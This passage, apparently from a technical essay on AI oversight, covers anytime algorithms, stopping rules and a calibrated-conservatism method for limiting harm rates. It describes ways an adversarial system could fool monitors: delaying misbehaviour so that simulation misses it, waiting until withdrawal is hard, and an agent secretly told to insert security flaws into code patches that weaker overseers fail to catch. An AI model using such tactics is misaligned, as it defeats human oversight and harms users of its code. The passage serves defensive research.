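Horvitz had already developed a similar idea for medical decisions in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). Horvitz and Breese's *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990) lists four properties such a method should have: any amount of computation should produce something of value, more computation should produce more value, a small cut in computation should reduce that value only slightly, and the answer should converge on the ideal one.

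Correctness in the limit guarantees only that a procedure's answers converge to the correct one. A gatekeeper that displays "safe" until it finds a violation always has an answer, but if the program is unsafe, that answer is just as wrong right before the gatekeeper finds the violation as it was at the start.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer after each amount of computing time. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes of profile, two of which are common in oversight.

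With diminishing returns, the answer improves quickly at first and then more slowly. In sampling, for example, a thousand samples without a failure bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.3%, and the next thousand bring it down only to 0.15%.

With one-shot improvement, a computation has no value until a certain time and its full value from then on. Anyone who stops it earlier has to fall back on a default reaction. Searching for a safety proof works the same way, except that nobody knows beforehand whether or when the search will find one.

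How answers improve with computing time also affects how to divide that time between tasks. If all the tasks have diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy give each small slice of time to the task that would gain most from it. A supervisor testing ten systems by sampling could do the same. This doesn't work for ten proof searches, because none of them shows any gain until it succeeds. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the further problems of combining several anytime algorithms in one system.

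A single curve of quality against time doesn't show how much the results vary. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) therefore uses a table that gives the probability of each level of quality after each amount of time. These probabilities come from running the algorithm on many past problems.

### Algorithms that need a time limit in advance

Contract algorithms give a good answer only if the user sets the time limit at the start, whereas a user can stop an interruptible algorithm at any moment and still get an answer. A recursive debate with a fixed number of rounds is a contract algorithm, because a debate that stops halfway hasn't reached a question that a person can easily judge.

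To make a contract algorithm interruptible, we can run it repeatedly with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, and keep the answer from the longest finished run. The first four runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes. The fifth takes 16 minutes, so it finishes after 31. The worst moment to interrupt is just before it ends, when almost 31 minutes have passed and the best answer still comes from the 8-minute run.

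In general, the run of length 2^(k+1) finishes at time

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k+1) = 2^(k+2) − 1,

and until then the longest finished run has length 2^k. The time spent is always less than four times that length. Someone who had known the deadline could have used all of the time for one run, so not knowing it costs at most a factor of four.

Doubling is the best choice of multiplier. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the worst-case factor approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, cite a proof that no other sequence of time limits does better on a single processor. They prove that with m processors the best possible factor is

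(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m,

which is about 2.6 for two processors and approaches 1 as m grows.

These results assume that a longer run never gives a worse answer. That isn't guaranteed for debates between imperfect models or for reasoning models, which sometimes abandon a correct answer. The doubling schedule also ensures only that the supervisor has an 8-minute answer, and gives no information about whether that answer is right.

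### The value of a computation

More computing is worthwhile if it is likely to lead to a better decision and doesn't cost too much. The value of a computation is

(expected value of the best action after computing) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of computing).

Suppose deploying a system yields 10 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is unsafe, and holding it back yields 0. With a 2% chance that the system is unsafe, deployment has an expected value of

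0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2,

so the supervisor should hold it back. Deployment becomes the better choice when the chance of harm is below 10/1,010, or about 0.99%.

An hour of checking would lower the estimated chance of harm to 0.5% with probability 0.6, and otherwise raise it to 4.25%. (The average should still be 2%, because otherwise the supervisor could correct the estimate without checking.) At 0.5%, deployment is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95. At 4.25%, the supervisor holds the system back and gets 0. The expected value after the hour is 0.6 × 4.95 = 2.97, compared with 0 now. The supervisor should therefore do the check if spending the hour on it would lose less than 2.97 in value.

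The hour has value only because its result could change the decision. If it could move the estimate only to 1.5% or 3%, the supervisor would hold the system back either way, so the hour would be worth nothing even though it would make the estimate more accurate.

Longer computation has drawbacks besides electricity use. Horvitz separates the benefit of better information about the medical problem from the drawbacks of the computation itself, such as a delay in treatment or a recommendation that the doctor can't understand. These drawbacks depend on the situation, so it may be worth running the same program for an hour in one case and a second in another.

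### Monitoring progress

If the profile is reliable and varies little, a supervisor can choose the running time before starting. Otherwise, checking progress along the way is better. Hansen and Zilberstein use a profile that gives the probability of each level of quality after a certain amount of additional time, based on the current level. They assume that the current level contains all the information needed for the prediction.

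A simple rule is to compare stopping now with stopping after exactly one more step, and to continue only if the extra step is worth more than the time it takes. This is the best possible rule if the expected gain from a step never grows and the value of that time never falls. Under those conditions, once a step isn't worth taking, no later step will be.

The rule can stop too early when the benefit comes after a delay. Suppose the check in the deployment example takes two hours at a cost of 1 per hour. The first hour is spent only on setting up the test and the second on running it, with the same possible results as before. Looking one hour ahead, the supervisor sees a cost of 1 and no change in the decision, and stops.

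Hansen and Zilberstein avoid this by working backwards (dynamic programming). Once the test is ready, running it is worth 2.97 − 1 = 1.97, so the supervisor should continue. Setting it up is therefore worth 1.97 − 1 = 0.97, so the supervisor should start. For a general profile, a computer can use this method to prepare in advance a table listing whether to stop or continue at each time and level of quality.

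Researchers knew early on that looking one step ahead was a simplification. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) evaluated each step of a search as if it were the last, and called this assumption "untenable in general". Their program still easily beat a standard search method at Othello while examining far fewer positions.

The assumption can lead to much larger losses on other problems. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) tested stopping rules on an algorithm that searches for a short route through a set of cities. With 50 cities and profiles compiled from past problems, the one-step rule lost an average of 33.8% of the utility, and the rule that looked further ahead lost 1.8%. With 90 cities, the losses were 55.6% and 3.7%. Progress on such problems often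 pauses before the next improvement, and the one-step rule tends to stop at a pause. An evaluator who gives up on a model because its score hasn't risen between 5 million and 20 million tokens makes the same mistake.

Checking progress can also take a lot of time or effort, for example if a person has to review each provisional answer. Hansen and Zilberstein include this in the calculation, which then also determines how long to wait before the next check.

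### When nobody can observe the quality of an answer

Monitoring requires a measure of the current answer's quality. In the route problem, the length of the current route is easy to measure, but a length of 250 might be excellent for one set of cities and poor for another. Quality depends on how close the route is to the shortest possible length, which is usually unknown. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that when an algorithm estimates a number, nobody can know the exact error until the algorithm has converged. The quality of a safety verdict is whether it is correct, which the supervisor needs the procedure to determine.

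When a procedure gives a sound bound on the answer, an overseer can use the bound's width to decide when to stop. *Bounded Conditioning* (1989) describes a method that splits a probability calculation into cases and keeps track of the ones it hasn't considered, so it can give limits on the answer at any stage. BEAVER bounds a language model's responses in the same way. Confidence sequences give similar bounds on failure rates estimated from samples, with a stated chance of error.

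A supervisor can also stop computing once sound bounds both fall on the same side of the decision threshold, even if they are still far apart, because more precision can't change the decision. In the deployment example, the supervisor should deploy if the chance of harm is below 0.99%. If the bounds place that chance between 0.1% and 0.8%, deployment is the better choice wherever the true value lies. If they place it between 2% and 30%, the supervisor should hold the system back.

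Without bounds, the supervisor has to rely on a profile from past cases. A company might run its checker on older systems whose safety later became clear, and find that after an hour 99% of the verdicts were right. Svegliato and colleagues list several drawbacks of such profiles, which apply even to ordinary planning problems:

- Compiling one often takes more than a thousand past problems.
- The algorithm has to solve each of them completely, which may be infeasible.
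- Any change to the algorithm, the problem or the system means starting again.
- The average may not describe the case at hand.
- The past problems come from a predicted distribution, which may differ from the real one.

Solving every past problem completely is especially difficult for a procedure that is correct only in the limit, because nobody can tell when it has finished. The company can include in its profile only the systems whose safety someone has established by other means, and these may be the easy ones. Suppose it runs the checker on 1,000 systems, learns the truth about 900, and finds that the checker was right about 891 of them after an hour. The profile would show 99% accuracy, but if the checker was wrong about all of the other 100, its real accuracy was 89.1%.

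Svegliato and colleagues fit a curve to the progress of the current run and extend it, so they need no data from past problems. On the 50-city routes, this reduced the loss to 14.3% for the one-step rule and 1.1% for the rule that looks further ahead. But the method needs a visible measure of quality that improves fairly smoothly. A guess about whether a program will halt doesn't change before the program halts, so the best-fitting curve is flat whether or not the program is about to halt.

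An adversary can make even an accurate profile useless. If the checker is right about 99% of ordinary systems after an hour, an adversary can submit only systems from the other 1%, which can be easy to create. For example, a program can delay its misbehaviour by first counting to a large number. Each digit added to that number makes the delay ten times longer, so a supervisor who relies on simulation needs ten times as much computation. Waiting for the verdict to look stable doesn't solve this, and can fail even without an adversary, as Lu's experiment with stopping rules showed.

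To be safe against every adversary, a profile would have to supply a computable modulus, and none exists for an undecidable class of questions.

### Acting without a reliable profile

If the supervisor can't trust any profile, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the deployment example have no basis, and neither does the value of 2.97. The 2% chance of harm may be just as doubtful. The supervisor can still compare policies by what they yield if the system is safe and if it is unsafe. The table does this with invented but plausible numbers.

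| Policy | Assumption | If safe | If unsafe | Average at a 2% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy every system | None | 10 | −1,000 | −10.2 |
| Refuse every system | Refusing costs nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve only with a certificate | 30% of safe systems get one | 3 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Limit the scope | Halves the benefit and caps the loss at 100 | 5 | −100 | 2.9 |
| Deploy reversibly and keep checking | Withdrawal costs 50 and comes in time for 90% of unsafe systems | 10 | −145 | 6.9 |

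A supervisor who refuses every system by default needs no computation and never approves an unsafe one. This policy gets a perfect score if performance is measured only by the number of unsafe approvals, but it incurs a loss of 10 for every safe system.

Refusing can also do harm, so a default can't be assumed safe until someone has checked what happens when the supervisor uses it. Suppose the system would repair a fault that otherwise causes a loss of 30. Refusing then yields −30, which is worse than the −10.2 from deploying, even though deploying is dangerous. The robot at the conveyor belt has the same problem, because the object still reaches the end if the robot does nothing.

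One policy is to approve a system only if there is a certificate that it is safe, as in proof-carrying code. This policy rejects some safe systems, but it never approves an unsafe one, provided the certificate is valid and covers the harm in question. Searching for a certificate takes computation, and making systems easy to verify takes work. The supervisor still has to decide when to give up a search, and a bad profile can make this decision worse, but stopping at the wrong time can only waste time or lose a safe system.

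**Limiting scope or duration.** A limit on scope, such as a cap on how much money a system can spend, reduces the possible loss. In the table, it raises the highest chance of harm at which deployment is worthwhile from 0.99% to 4.8%. It also gives up the extra benefit that a less restricted system would have provided. The limit must work however the system behaves, which requires separate evidence, but this is usually easier to find than evidence about the system's behaviour in general.

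Limiting the duration makes the question decidable, as the gatekeeper's time limit did. But simulating the whole run may take as much computation as the real use, and the supervisor may not know the inputs in advance. If the supervisor keeps renewing a short approval, the risks also add up, as they did over repeated actions in the test of the Bayesian guardrail.

Taking reversible steps while checking continues suits procedures that are correct in the limit, because a supervisor who always follows the latest verdict reverses course only finitely many times.

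However, counting reversals leaves out the harm done before them, as does Kelly's preference for few changes of verdict. In the table, the policy is worth more than refusing only if the supervisor withdraws at least 54% of unsafe systems in time. An adversary can wait until people depend on the system and it has become hard to withdraw. Some steps only look reversible. For example, a supervisor can shut down a program that has leaked a secret, but this doesn't undo the leak.

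To keep steps reversible, someone also has to maintain backups, keep the old system ready, and postpone any use that people couldn't undo. The table leaves out this work and delay.

### Calibrated caution

A supervisor can also start with some level of caution and adjust it after seeing what happens. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that does this for an AI agent and guarantees a limit on the average rate of harm.

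At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for how useful it seems. One of them is a fallback that the method assumes to be harmless, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score every action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The method then chooses the action with the highest value of

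U − λ × Δ,

where λ is the level of caution. The penalty is adapted from attainable utility preservation, an earlier method that discourages an agent from greatly changing what it could achieve on a range of other goals, and so encourages reversible behaviour.

After each action, the supervisor reports a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and the method updates λ:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful action, so λ shows no net change when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the 5% target.

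The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After N actions, λ has changed by η × (total loss − αN). Let L be a level of caution at which the method always chooses the fallback. Since the fallback causes no loss, λ falls whenever it is above L, so it can never exceed L + η if it starts below that level. If λ starts at λ₀, then

average loss ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/N.

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chooses. If L = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the extra term is 11/N, so with a target of 5%, the average loss is at most 8.7% after 300 actions and 6% after 1,100.

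The supervisor has to know L to calculate such a figure, and L depends on the overseers. If they give a harmful action almost the same scores as the fallback, the penalty is tiny, and only a very high λ will prevent that action. If the scores are identical, no λ is high enough. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every action other than the fallback has some penalty.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of coming from an agent with secret instructions to insert a security flaw. The fallback was the lowest-effort patch, which never came from such an agent. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each given the patch and four random files from the project.

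The table shows how often the method chose a patch with an inserted flaw and how often its choice solved the problem. For comparison, the last column gives the average solve rate from choosing randomly between the thorough patch and the fallback, with the odds set to produce the same rate of flaws.

| Policy | Patches with an inserted flaw | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
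| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

Flaw rates were close to or below the targets, as the theorem predicts. The gain in usefulness was small. With a target of 5%, the method solved 7 more problems than the fallback and let through 15 flawed patches. Random choice would have done nearly as well, which suggests the overseers weren't very good at telling flawed patches from sound ones.

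But random choice hits the target only if someone knows the rate of flaws beforehand and that rate stays the same. The method adapts when the rate changes. In a test where the chance of secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the method kept the rate of flaws within about 2 percentage points of the target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let it rise well above the target.

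In a text adventure game, an agent given target rates of 5%, 10% and 15% for ethical violations had actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. An agent without constraints had a rate of 21.5%. With the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as the unconstrained one. Caution reduced performance less here than in the software test because ethical choices in this game often earned high rewards too.

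The method doesn't need a profile, but it does need a report of whether each action caused harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the guarantee still holds if these reports contain random errors that average out to zero. But if the supervisor consistently misses half of the violations, the true violation rate can be twice the target. Reports can also arrive late, but if a harm can take up to D further actions to come to light, the bound on the total loss rises by D. No such D exists for harms that may stay hidden indefinitely.

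Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls an average. In the deployment example, meeting a 5% target exactly would yield 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 per system. Lowering the target isn't enough by itself, because the method adjusts in response to harm that has already happened. With L = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the guarantee allows a total loss of 11 even if the target is zero, which could mean 11 catastrophes. A supervisor who knows L can remove this allowance by starting λ at L + η. But if the target is zero, λ never falls and the agent uses the fallback forever.
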